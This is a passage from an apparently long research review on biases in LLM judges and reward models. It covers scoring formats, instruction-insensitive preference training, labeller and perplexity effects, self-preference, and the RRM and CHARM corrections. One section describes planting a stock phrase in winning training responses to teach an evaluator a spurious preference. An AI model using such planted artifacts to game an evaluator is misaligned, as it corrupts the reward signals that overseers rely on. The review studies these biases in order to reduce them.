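*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, and found that the better method depends on the responses. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

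| Judge | LLMBar, separate | LLMBar, side by side | MT-Bench, separate | MT-Bench, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4 | 36.1 | 51.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 54.6 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 52.3 | 69.4 |

Scoring responses separately helped on LLMBar, but by only 2 points for GPT-4o. Zeng and colleagues had found no advantage for GPT-4 on the Neighbor pairs, but their whole-number ratings often tied. Jeong and colleagues avoided ties on LLMBar by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. They didn't do this on MT-Bench, so ties probably account for some of the poor results there.

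The judges' explanations suggest that side-by-side comparison affects how much weight a judge gives a flaw more than whether it notices the flaw. Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations behind wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described the weaknesses of the response the judge chose. By this account, many of the wrong verdicts came from bias rather than a failure to notice flaws. Some of the labels are debatable, though. In the example they print, the instruction asks for a witty headline about a study linking spinach to intelligence, and the response labeled wrong is "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!"

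Scoring each response separately also has weaknesses. In *Before the Action* (2026), 95 to 98% of the scores in scientific fields were 4 or higher out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish good work from better work. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that scores also shift with details of the judging prompt, such as the order of the items in the scoring guide. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that scores vary with the language of a response, but that judges remain good at picking the better of two responses in the same language.

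Judges can also pick winners in direct comparisons when their scores for the answers barely differ on average. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 on a ten-point scale. It still picked winners when comparing answers directly, but many of its choices changed when it judged the same pair again.

Current models' verdicts still often depend on whether they score answers separately or compare them. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's separate scores and its comparisons agreed on 74% of the pairs in their easier set when it gave no reasoning. Neither method is always better. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash matched people's subjective ratings up to 4 points more often with comparisons.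 That task had no polished wrong answers, so it resembles MT-Bench more than LLMBar.

Side-by-side comparison may also explain part of the gap between small classifiers and small generative judges on JudgeBiasBench. The generative judges compared responses side by side, while reward models always score them separately. When Jeong and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Prometheus 2 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, it chose correctly 39.2% of the time when it compared responses side by side and 48.9% when it scored them separately. Scoring responses separately with JudgeBiasBench's generative judges would show how much of their higher rates comes from the comparison, but nobody has done this yet.

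## Can preference data and the training objective teach an evaluator to ignore the instruction?

Ordinary preference data can teach an evaluator to pay little attention to the instruction. Both responses in a training pair usually address the same request, so features of the responses alone often predict which one won. Human labellers are only partly responsible, because they notice when a response answers the wrong request and tend to prefer the one that keeps to the requested format, but few training pairs differ in either way. Better training data helps somewhat. Adding responses written for other instructions raised one evaluator's accuracy on hard chat pairs from 51.5% to 65.6%.

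### How the loss can fall without the instruction

A labeller may prefer a response because it serves the instruction better, or because of features unrelated to the instruction, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, call these features *artifacts* and argue that ordinary training can't reliably separate the two causes. If 80% of the winning responses are longer than the losing ones, an evaluator can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer response.

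An evaluator that only counted words would also do quite well on the Bradley-Terry loss. If the longer response wins 80% of pairs, always giving it a lead of 1.39 points lowers the average loss to 0.50, compared with 0.69 for scoring every pair as a tie. The bias in real data is weaker. In the roughly 700,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues used, the longer response won about 60% of the time, and the best length rule would lower the loss only to 0.67. Length alone therefore predicts little in that dataset, although an evaluator can combine it with many other artifacts.

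Mao and colleagues describe a more general problem. There are so many possible responses that the same two almost never appear together under different instructions, so nothing in the data contradicts an evaluator that ranks them the same way whatever the user asked. Suppose a dataset did pair the landlord's plain sentence with the four-paragraph letter under two instructions, one requesting a plain sentence and the other a gracious letter, with opposite labels. An evaluator that ignored the instruction would get one of the two comparisons wrong, and its average loss on them could not fall below 0.69.

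Mao and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave this way, using QRM-Llama3-8B and two of its training datasets. They kept each pair of responses but replaced the prompt with random ones from the same dataset. Across these prompts, the difference between the two scores still centred on its original value. This is compatible with Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's finding that a response's score drops sharply with a random prompt, because the difference stays the same if both scores drop by the same amount.

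Preference labels are partly predictable without the instruction. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied seven preference datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a text's content, and used the difference between two responses' embeddings to predict which was preferred. Including the prompt in the embeddings didn't improve the predictions.

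The labellers may still have taken the prompt into account. Movva and colleagues suggest that a response often reveals what the user asked for, as when it begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". An evaluator could then judge part of the fit from the response alone, much as the maths reward models in Xu and colleagues' experiments could when the question was missing. A general-purpose embedding may also be too coarse to capture whether a response kept to a word limit. But if the prompt adds so little to predicting the labels, training an evaluator on them does little to make it attend closely to the prompt.

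### Why more data of the same kind may not help

Liu and colleagues model the problem with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The instruction and the two responses together determine S, how much better one response serves the request than the other. The responses alone determine A, the artifacts. S affects the label, and the open question is whether A does too.

They prove in Proposition 3.1 that ordinary training can't always answer this question. The proof uses an extreme case in which S and A are perfectly correlated. For example, the response that serves the request better might always be longer, by an amount proportional to its advantage. An evaluator could then shift all its weight from fit to length without changing any prediction. The labels would look the same whether people cared about fit, length or both, and more pairs of the same kind wouldn't reveal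 which.

Real data is less extreme. In about 40% of the pairs in the team's dataset, the preferred response was not the longer one, and each of those pairs is evidence against a pure length rule. The proposition therefore shows that a dataset can fit more than one explanation of people's preferences, but not that any particular dataset does.

### Adding responses to other instructions

The remedy in *RRM* is to break the correlation with responses that don't belong to the instruction. Liu and colleagues did this in four steps:

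1. For each training example, they drew two other examples at random. This gave them one instruction and six responses, two written for that instruction and four for something else.
2. They paired each on-topic response with each off-topic one and labelled the on-topic response as the winner, which made eight new examples.
3. They paired the four off-topic responses with one another and labelled every pair a tie, which made six more.
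4. They had an evaluator trained on the original data judge a random half of the new examples, and kept those on which its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. Many of the others were too easy to be useful.

In the boiler case, the plain sentence and the letter would both beat a recipe for lentil soup, which would tie with a poem about autumn.

An evaluator that ignored the instruction could only guess on the eight examples with a winner. Before the filtering step, every response appears in such examples four times as a winner, with its own instruction, and four times as a loser, with a different one. Length, polish and stock phrases are therefore equally common among winners and losers.

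The final training set had 2.4 million examples, including the original 700,000. These totals imply that only about a third of the new examples passed the filter, so the ordinary evaluator could already handle most of the mismatches.

The researchers trained evaluators from two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. These evaluators read the instruction and both responses together and answer A or B, instead of scoring each response separately. The table shows their percentage accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models.

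| Evaluator | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, original data | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| 9B, with added examples | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| 2B, original data | 96.5 | 42.5 | 72.7 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| 2B, with added examples | 97.2 | 49.0 | 72.7 | 70.1 | 72.3 |

The Chat Hard category is the most relevant because it draws on LLMBar, where many of the wrong responses are good answers to a similar request. The larger evaluator gained 14 points on Chat Hard, while the smaller one gained 6.5, which only brought it up to chance.

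Reasoning accuracy fell in both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and coding, which could explain a lack of improvement but not a decline. A possible cause is that in half of the eight examples with a winner, the winner is a response that people had originally rejected, which for a maths problem may be an incorrect solution. The researchers raise a similar concern about safety, since their rules can make an unsafe response the winner or tie it with a safe one.

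### A planted phrase

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues created an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the winning responses in the original data and to none of the losing ones. They then trained one evaluator on this data and another on the same data plus mismatched examples.

To test the evaluators, the researchers had a Gemma model write 8 or 64 responses to each prompt and added the phrase to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them. An evaluator unaffected by the phrase would select responses containing it at about the same rate as it was added. The ordinary evaluator selected them more often than the one trained with mismatched examples. The result was similar when they added bold type and an emoji instead.

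This experiment shows that ordinary training can teach an evaluator to reward a meaningless feature. But the planted phrase was an unusually strong clue, because every response that contained it had won. Real artifacts are less reliable, as the 60% figure for length illustrates. The experiment also didn't measure whether the phrase could make an evaluator choose a response that broke the instruction.

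### Best-of-N and the role of length

Liu and colleagues also used the 9B evaluators for best-of-N selection on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a chatbot's answers with GPT-4's. Its length-controlled win rate estimates how often the chatbot's answers would win if length did not affect the comparison.

| Selection | Evaluator | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters |
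|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Original data | 50.1% | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | With added examples | 53.2% | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Original data | 57.6% | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | With added examples | 63.0% | 62.8% | 1,770 |

The answers chosen by the new evaluator were more than 40% shorter and still won more often. The filtering step may have contributed to this. After filtering, the winning responses in the training data were shorter on average than the losing ones, so the evaluator may have learned a slight preference for brevity instead of becoming indifferent to length.

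A comparison with ODIN, an earlier method that removes only the effect of length, suggests that much of the benefit comes from correcting for length. The researchers used each evaluator to choose training examples for a chatbot, then scored the chatbots on MT-Bench. The chatbot trained with the ordinary evaluator scored 7.27 out of 10, the one trained with ODIN scored 8.39, and the one trained with the new evaluator scored 8.31. The new method did better than ODIN on AlpacaEval 2, with a length-controlled win rate of 52.5% compared with 48.3%.

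### What mismatched responses can't teach

The added examples teach an evaluator to recognise the topic, but they don't directly teach it to check finer requirements. In the boiler case, the sentence and the letter both beat the soup recipe, but no added example compares the sentence with the letter. An evaluator could fit every added label by giving all off-topic responses the same low score, and still pick the letter because it prefers the more polished of any two on-topic responses.

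This is a problem for Proposition 3.2 in *RRM*, which states that training on the added examples removes the arrow from artifacts to the label. The evaluator just described agrees with all the added labels, yet artifacts still determine its verdict whenever both responses are on topic. Training on the original pairs even encourages this, because longer responses win more often in them.

The improvement on Chat Hard suggests that the two cases are not so separate in real networks. An evaluator that has learned to discount length and polish in off-topic responses may rely on them less in general. But the evaluator still chose wrongly on a third of Chat Hard, and *RRM* doesn't test individual constraints, such as a word limit or a required fact. The violations in IF-RewardBench, where a response is on topic but breaks one requirement out of five, are very different from any of the added examples.

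### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues use mismatched prompts to measure the bias instead of adding them to the training data. They apply their split between prompt-free (response-only) and prompt-related (instruction-dependent) reward to the *reward gap*, one response's score minus the other's. The prompt-related gap is what remains after subtracting the prompt-free gap, which they choose so that the remainder favours neither response on average:

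average over prompts of sigmoid(reward gap − prompt-free gap) = 1/2.

This condition comes from information theory. The prompt-related preference should carry no information about the prompt-free preference, but as much information of its own as possible. The second requirement rules out a useless solution in which the prompt-related gap is infinite for every pair and the prompt-free gap cancels it out.

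The average falls steadily as the prompt-free gap rises, so software can find the right value by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible answers. In the boiler example, for instance, the first invented evaluator gives the letter a lead over the sentence of −0.5 when the landlord wants a plain sentence and 3.5 when the landlord wants a gracious letter. We assume the two requests are equally likely.

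1. Try a prompt-free gap of 0. The average of sigmoid(−0.5) and sigmoid(3.5) is 0.67, so the gap must be larger.
2. Try 2. The average of sigmoid(−2.5) and sigmoid(1.5) is 0.45, so the gap must be smaller.
3. The search closes in on 1.5, where the two values are 0.12 and 0.88 and the average is 0.5.

The answer matches the 1.5 points that this evaluator awards for polish. The remaining, prompt-related gap is 2 points against the letter for one request and 2 points in its favour for the other. The second invented evaluator, whose leads are 1.3 and 1.7, also has a prompt-free gap of 1.5, but its prompt-related gap is only 0.2 in either direction.

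Averaging the scores themselves would be simpler, but Mao and colleagues show that it can mislead. Suppose one response scores a million for 0.1% of prompts and 0 for the rest, while another scores 0 for that 0.1% and 1 for the rest. The first has a much higher average, but the second scores higher for 99.9% of prompts.

In practice, it is hard to decide which prompts to average over. Ideally, each prompt would be weighted by how likely it is to have produced these two responses, which researchers can calculate if they have the model that wrote them. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the pair's real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. The result depends on that fixed weight. If the real prompt had all the weight, the whole reward gap would count as prompt-free. The random prompts are also mostly unrelated to either response, so the estimate partly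 reflects which response the reward model prefers when neither is on topic.

### Choosing which pairs to train on

Mao and colleagues use this estimate to decide which pairs a reward model should learn from next. During training, they calculate the prompt-free part of the gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The model trains on the pair if this part is below a threshold; otherwise the pair returns to the pool and can be drawn again, up to a fixed number of times. At each step, an algorithm sorts the latest values into a low and a high group, and the threshold follows a running average of the boundary between them.

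A pair in which the plain sentence beat the letter would have a prompt-free gap of −1.5, so it would be used in training immediately. That update would either weaken the model's preference for polish or strengthen its attention to the request. A pair in which a polished response beat a clumsy one might have a large positive gap. Training on that pair could just strengthen the preference for polish, so it is used later.

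The first tests of the new method used two deliberately distorted versions of SHP, a dataset based on Reddit votes. In the length-biased version, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. With ordinary training, a small Llama model quickly developed a large prompt-free gap in favour of longer responses. With the new method, the prompt-free gaps stayed closer to zero.

The other version contained reversed copies of the pairs. If the longer response had won originally, the copy's prompt included a request for a response "as short as possible", and the shorter response was labeled the winner. If the shorter response had won, the request was for one as long as possible, and the labels were again swapped. The same two responses appeared with opposite labels, so the right label could be determined only from the prompt. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

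| Training data | Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-biased | Ordinary | 78.0 | 29.8 | 36.4 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Length-biased | Prioritised | 86.8 | 31.1 | 45.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| With reversed copies | Ordinary | 80.7 | 28.5 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 46.4 |
| With reversed copies | Prioritised | 84.3 | 30.9 | 43.2 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| No reversed copies | Ordinary | 84.9 | 31.3 | 42.8 | 49.0 | 52.0 |

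Prioritising pairs raised the average by about five points on both distorted datasets, but accuracy on Chat Hard, which contains the pairs most like the boiler case, barely changed from around 30%. Reducing the preference for length was evidently not enough for a small model to detect that a response answered the wrong request.

The reversed copies should have encouraged the model to use the prompt, but with ordinary training it developed a strong prompt-free preference for the responses people had originally rejected. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the copies being easier to learn, since length alone determines their labels. Their method prioritised the original pairs, which brought the average back to roughly what it was without the copies. The model may therefore have recovered because training largely avoided the copies. RewardBench scores don't show whether it learned to favour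 short responses when the prompt asked for them.

The method helped larger models more on ordinary data. The next table compares three ways of training reward models on 300,000 pairs from the collection used in *RRM*. Unlike the evaluators in *RRM*, these models score each response separately.

| Model | Method | Chat Hard | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 50 | 78 | 72 |
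| Llama 3 8B | *RRM* | 56 | 82 | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B | Prioritised | 59 | 89 | 82 |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary | 49 | 69 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | *RRM* | 52 | 70 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | Prioritised | 56 | 81 | 75 |

This is also a useful check from a different team on *RRM*. Mismatched responses again improved Chat Hard accuracy, but by 3 to 6 points instead of 14, and reasoning accuracy didn't fall. Mao and colleagues think their method does better because it trains only on pairs that people labelled, whereas the invented labels in *RRM* can interfere with real preferences. The additive split is only approximate, so they use it to choose training pairs and don't treat the prompt-related part as a corrected score.

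### Do human labellers supply the bias?

People are good at noticing when a response answers a different request. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowd workers to rate summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. As an attention check, they sometimes included a response that the same model had written for a different input. The workers rated it below the other response more than 97% of the time. They would probably have agreed with most of the winners in *RRM*'s mismatched examples, but annotators rarely face such a choice in ordinary preference data.

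The workers were worse at judging each quality independently. They reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched responses, although neither depends on the input. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first and let it affect their other judgments.

Tone can create such an impression. In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden directions to make models write more or less assertively, then compared the crowd workers' error reports with their own careful checks. In assertive responses, the workers missed more factual errors and more misrepresentations of information from the request, both of which take effort to check. Assertiveness had no significant effect on whether they noticed irrelevant material or a broken formatting or length requirement, which are more visible.

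Newer studies measure which response features are associated with winning in preference datasets. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the responses in each pair on 40 traits, such as which was more verbose and which followed the requested output format more strictly. It then compared these judgments with people's choices in Chatbot Arena, MultiPref (labelled by both experts and non-experts) and PRISM (conversations about values and controversial topics). The table converts the paper's agreement statistics into percentages.

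| Dataset | Pairs that differ in format compliance | More compliant response wins | Pairs that differ in verbosity | More verbose response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 26% | 64% | 96% | 58% |
| MultiPref | 18% | 66% | 96% | 68% |
| PRISM | 11% | 75% | 94% | 64% |

When two responses differ in how well they follow the requested format, people favour the more compliant one about as reliably as they favour the more verbose one when verbosity differs, if not more so. But verbosity differs in nearly every pair, while compliance differs in at most a quarter. Out of 10,000 MultiPref pairs, the more verbose response wins about 3,400 more times than it loses, and the more compliant one only about 600 more. Training on this data would give a reward model far more evidence for verbosity than for compliance, even though the labellers cared about both.

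The compliance figures may be too low, because a language model detected the differences, and such judges often miss broken constraints. They also disagree about compliance. When Findeis and colleagues compared chatbots with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Claude Sonnet 4.5 no better at following the requested format (0.00 on a scale from −1 to 1), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it clearly better (0.26).

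Movva and colleagues found that using headings, lists and bold type was associated with a 19-point increase in a response's predicted win rate in Chatbot Arena, after controlling for length. Direct, on-topic answers also did well across the datasets they studied, with a gain of 36 points in Community Alignment, a collection of conversations about values. Labellers evidently reward attention to the request as well as presentation.

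Some preferences vary across datasets. Movva and colleagues report that Reddit users favoured jokes and informal language, while the labellers of PRISM and of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless answers, did not. According to *Dataset Featurization* (2025), responses with clear, distinct sections tended to win in HH-RLHF, while longer, more detailed responses tended to win in SHP. Developers often mix such datasets, so a reward model may learn a blend of stylistic preferences that no single group of labellers holds.

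These correlations don't prove that people choose responses because of their style. A longer answer may win because it includes a fact the user needed. But as Movva and colleagues point out, a model can learn a feature even if it didn't cause people's choices. A careful labeller who always picks the more complete response can still produce data that teaches a reward model to prefer length.

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove these patterns. In MultiPref, two groups of experts, two groups of non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the same 10,000 pairs. On the scale that Findeis and colleagues use, the link between verbosity and winning was 0.30 to 0.32 for the experts, 0.37 for the non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4-Turbo. The link between structured formatting and winning was 0.22 to 0.23 for the experts, 0.25 to 0.26 for the non-experts and 0.29 for GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers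 suggest that non-experts and language models may rely on simpler rules of thumb than experts do.

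## Do evaluators mistake familiar-sounding text for good text?

Evaluators often favour text that sounds familiar, but familiarity explains only part of their preferences. There is little evidence that it makes them overlook broken instructions. In one test with instructions that software could check, eleven of twelve judges passed their own failed responses more often than those of unrelated models, but the difference was statistically clear for only two.

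The suspected source of this bias is pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. A pretrained model assigns high probability to text that resembles its training data, and preference training later builds on that same model. If that probability influences the model's judgments, the model will favour smooth, conventional prose regardless of what the user asked for.

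### Perplexity

Researchers measure familiarity with *perplexity*, which is low when a text doesn't surprise the model. Software feeds the text to the model and records the probability p that the model gave each token before seeing it. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p).

A perplexity of 4 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Suppose a model gives the four words of "Your boiler is fixed" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. Replacing "fixed" with "mended", which has a probability of 1/128, keeps the meaning the same but lowers the product to 1/4,096 and doubles the perplexity to 8.

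Researchers can put the user's instruction before the response when they calculate perplexity. An answer to the wrong request should then look less probable, but averaging over a long response can hide this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the landlord's plain sentence has ten tokens and a perplexity of 4. The first ten tokens of the gracious letter are an unlikely reply to the request and have a perplexity of 64. The other 390 follow naturally from the text before them and have a perplexity of 3. The whole letter then has a perplexity of 3.2, which is lower than the plain sentence's, even though the plain sentence is the one that does what the landlord asked.

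### How well perplexity matches human ratings

Low perplexity indicates readable prose fairly well but relevance poorly. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of scoring text with seven language models. One used the perplexity of the response given the task, with no judging prompt. The other three used judging prompts of increasing detail: a general request to rate quality, the name of a criterion, and a full guide to what each score means. The team used eight datasets in which people had rated summaries, conversations, stories and solutions to problems on 34 criteria.

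The table shows the Pearson correlation between each kind of score and people's ratings on five criteria, averaged over the models. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

| Criterion | Perplexity | General prompt | Criterion named | Full guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Completeness | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
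| Naturalness | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Insightfulness | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 |

Perplexity barely correlated with people's ratings of groundedness, which the researchers class as a kind of relevance. The correlation was between 0.01 and 0.11 for the four models tested, while GPT-4-Turbo reached 0.32 to 0.37 with the judging prompts. On the dataset closest to the boiler case, which contains news summaries written to specific requests, all four methods did poorly, with average correlations between 0.13 and 0.16.

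More detailed judging prompts helped only modestly. Averaged over all criteria, GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human judgments was 0.41 with the general prompt, 0.47 with the criterion named and 0.47 with the full guide. For two smaller models, Mistral and Prometheus 2, perplexity matched human judgments better than any prompted score, even though Prometheus 2 was fine-tuned for judging.

These results make it harder to call a preference for familiar text a bias, because people also tend to rate such text as better written. The results also don't show that judges rely on perplexity when they give a verdict. Murugadoss and colleagues compared perplexity and the prompted scores with human ratings, but didn't report how closely the two matched each other. If the prompted scores simply reflected perplexity, they should have matched people's readability ratings about as well as perplexity did,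 but they matched them much less closely.

### Do judges prefer their own writing?

A language model writes by choosing tokens it considers probable, so its own text usually has low perplexity for it. *Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses unfairly, could therefore be a preference for familiar text. Early research suggested two explanations. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) linked self-preference to a judge's ability to recognise its own writing. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that judges favour low-perplexity text whoever wrote it, according to *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026). *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) also found that judges give higher scores to lower-perplexity text.

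A third possibility is that the judge's own response really is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by subtracting a reference judgment of quality from the judge's score and counting only the excess as self-preference. It also found that judges' attention weights were higher for their own responses, which might help cause the preference but could equally be a by-product.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, removed most of the doubt about quality by looking only at failures. They used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as a ban on commas. Twelve models responded to the prompts and then judged whether each response had met each instruction. For the instructions that a response had broken, the researchers calculated

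self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Dividing by the second share allows for judges that are lenient towards everyone.

| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.6% | 95.8% | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 94.9% | 87.6% | 1.08 |
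| Qwen 3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.9% | 36.6% | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |

GPT-5's ratio is the highest but very uncertain, because GPT-5 broke only 32 instructions and, as a judge, wrongly passed seven of them. Self-preference is clear only in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B. For most judges, it is a much smaller problem than missing violations altogether. Gemma 3 4B passed nearly every broken instruction, whoever wrote the response.

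Self-preference was far stronger on programming problems, where the judges had to predict whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass for 38.0% of its own failures but 1.9% of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Part of the reason is that models that program better make subtler mistakes, which all the judges found harder to detect. But when Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in four of the five groups for which they could calculate it. Even this need not be a preference for familiar style, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing the code may misunderstand it in the same way when judging it.

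The researchers also compared recognition with familiarity, using the nine judges with open weights. They asked each judge which responses it had written. On the programming problems, the overall ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own responses that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval the two ratios were close, at 1.16 and 1.09. Recognition therefore seems to matter for code, though a judge may be more likely to identify a program as its own if it looks correct.

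One test of the familiarity explanation divided the responses into four groups by their perplexity for each judge. In the most familiar quarter, where perplexity was lowest, the self-preference ratio was 0.94 on IFEval, so judges showed no sign of favoring their own responses when the others were just as familiar. The familiarity explanation predicts this, although IFEval showed little self-preference overall. On the programming problems, the ratio in the same group was 1.48, which suggests another cause. The estimates for the less familiar groups are mostly too uncertain to help, probably because few of a judge's own responses have high perplexity for it.

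Not every judge favours its own responses. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 17% of its own failures and 24% of those by unrelated models, while GPT-5 raised its own overall score by more than four points relative to the other judges. These figures are less certain than the IFEval ones because they rely on a majority vote of five models in place of known correct answers. On IFEval, where the correct answers are certain, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it. Self-preference was stronger when judges compared responses side by side than when they checked or scored them separately.

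### Familiar languages

Translation can also help separate familiarity from quality, because it can change how familiar an answer is without changing what it says. Zhou, Luo and colleagues used exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. Judges chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language. Although the judging prompt included an instruction to ignore the language, most judges leaned towards the English answer, especially when the question was also in English.

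To find out whether perplexity explained this, the researchers had to measure the familiarity of an answer's content apart from its phrasing:

1. The judge model answered the question in its own words.
2. GPT-4.1 rewrote the correct and incorrect answers in the style of that reply, keeping everything identical except the essential content.
3. The judge model processed each version, and the researchers calculated perplexity over the essential words alone.

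Judges tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9 to 16% of the variation in preferences. Even at the same difference in perplexity, M-Prometheus-14B, a judge trained for several languages, favoured an English answer more when its rival was in Chinese than when its rival was also in English. Familiarity with the wording therefore doesn't fully explain the preference for English. The unexplained part was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

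Two problems bias the estimate in opposite directions. The perplexity measurements are noisy, as the researchers acknowledge, which makes familiarity look less important than it is. But a model that can answer a question correctly will usually assign lower perplexity to the correct option than to the wrong one, so some of the correlation may reflect the model's knowledge rather than a bias toward familiar text.

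A more direct test would vary a response's perplexity while holding its content, compliance with the instruction and human-rated quality fixed. In the boiler example, researchers could write two versions of the letter that people found equally graceful, one more predictable to judge A and the other to judge B. If each judge chose the letter over the plain sentence more often when given the version more predictable to it, quality couldn't explain the difference, because both judges would have been given the same letters. The experiments on self-preference and translation come close, but neither varies the familiarity of a polished answer that ignores the request.

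### Reward models and their relatives

Reward models also tend to favour text from the language models they were built on, according to *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper that mainly introduces a new test of reward models. The researchers used reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen models to score eight chatbots' responses to 977 prompts. They converted the scores for each prompt into ranks because different reward models use different scales. On average, reward models built on Qwen ranked Qwen's responses higher than the other reward models did, and the same was true of Llama and Tulu.

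All the reward models in this comparison ranked the same responses, so differences in response quality can't explain why their rankings differ by family. The bias was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted among reward models trained on the same preference data. The data also had an effect, since training on Tulu's preference data, which includes responses by a Tulu model, strengthened the preference for Tulu.

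The result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because most of these reward models started from chatbots already trained to follow instructions. That later training may have biased them toward certain layouts or phrases. Malik and colleagues also didn't measure perplexity, so the bias they found could have a cause other than familiarity.

Reward models can overvalue chatbots outside their own family too. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, compared reward scores with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, which summarise people's votes. If an overvalued chatbot O and a reference chatbot R have ratings E_O and E_R, people should prefer O with probability

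P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_R − E_O)/400)).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. The researchers then worked out how often O would win according to the reward scores and called this P̂. Their measure of disagreement is

mismatch = |P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

If people would choose O 40% of the time and the reward scores imply they would choose it 80% of the time, the mismatch is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. When Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a small chatbot with extra preference training, was compared with GPT-4o-mini, the mismatch was 0.64 for one Skywork reward model and 0.16 for the least affected of the five reward models. Some reward models scored the small chatbot above much stronger chatbots.

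Most of the chatbots that reward models overvalued had been through such preference training, which suggests that pretraining is not the cause. Similar training methods or data may have taught these chatbots to produce the features that reward models reward. In the responses that the Skywork model preferred, emoji appeared 2.4 times as often as in those it rejected, and bold type 1.2 times as often.

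CHARM adds a constant to every score for the overvalued chatbot, chosen so that the chatbot's predicted win rate matches the one from the Elo ratings. The researchers used the corrected scores to relabel 20,000 pairs of responses, then trained the reward model on the relabeled pairs. On the chat questions in RM-Bench, a test with subtle errors and varied styles, the Skywork model's accuracy rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the same responses with the original labels raised it to only 68.9%.

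The correction is crude, however, because it lowers the score of every response by the overvalued chatbot, including those that followed the instruction better than the reference chatbot's. The new labels also overcorrect for emoji, which became more common in the rejected responses than in the preferred ones. And the Elo ratings include people's own liking for attractive formatting, so a reward model that matches the ratings perfectly could still favour polished responses.

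### Do verdicts follow from the judge's own criteria?
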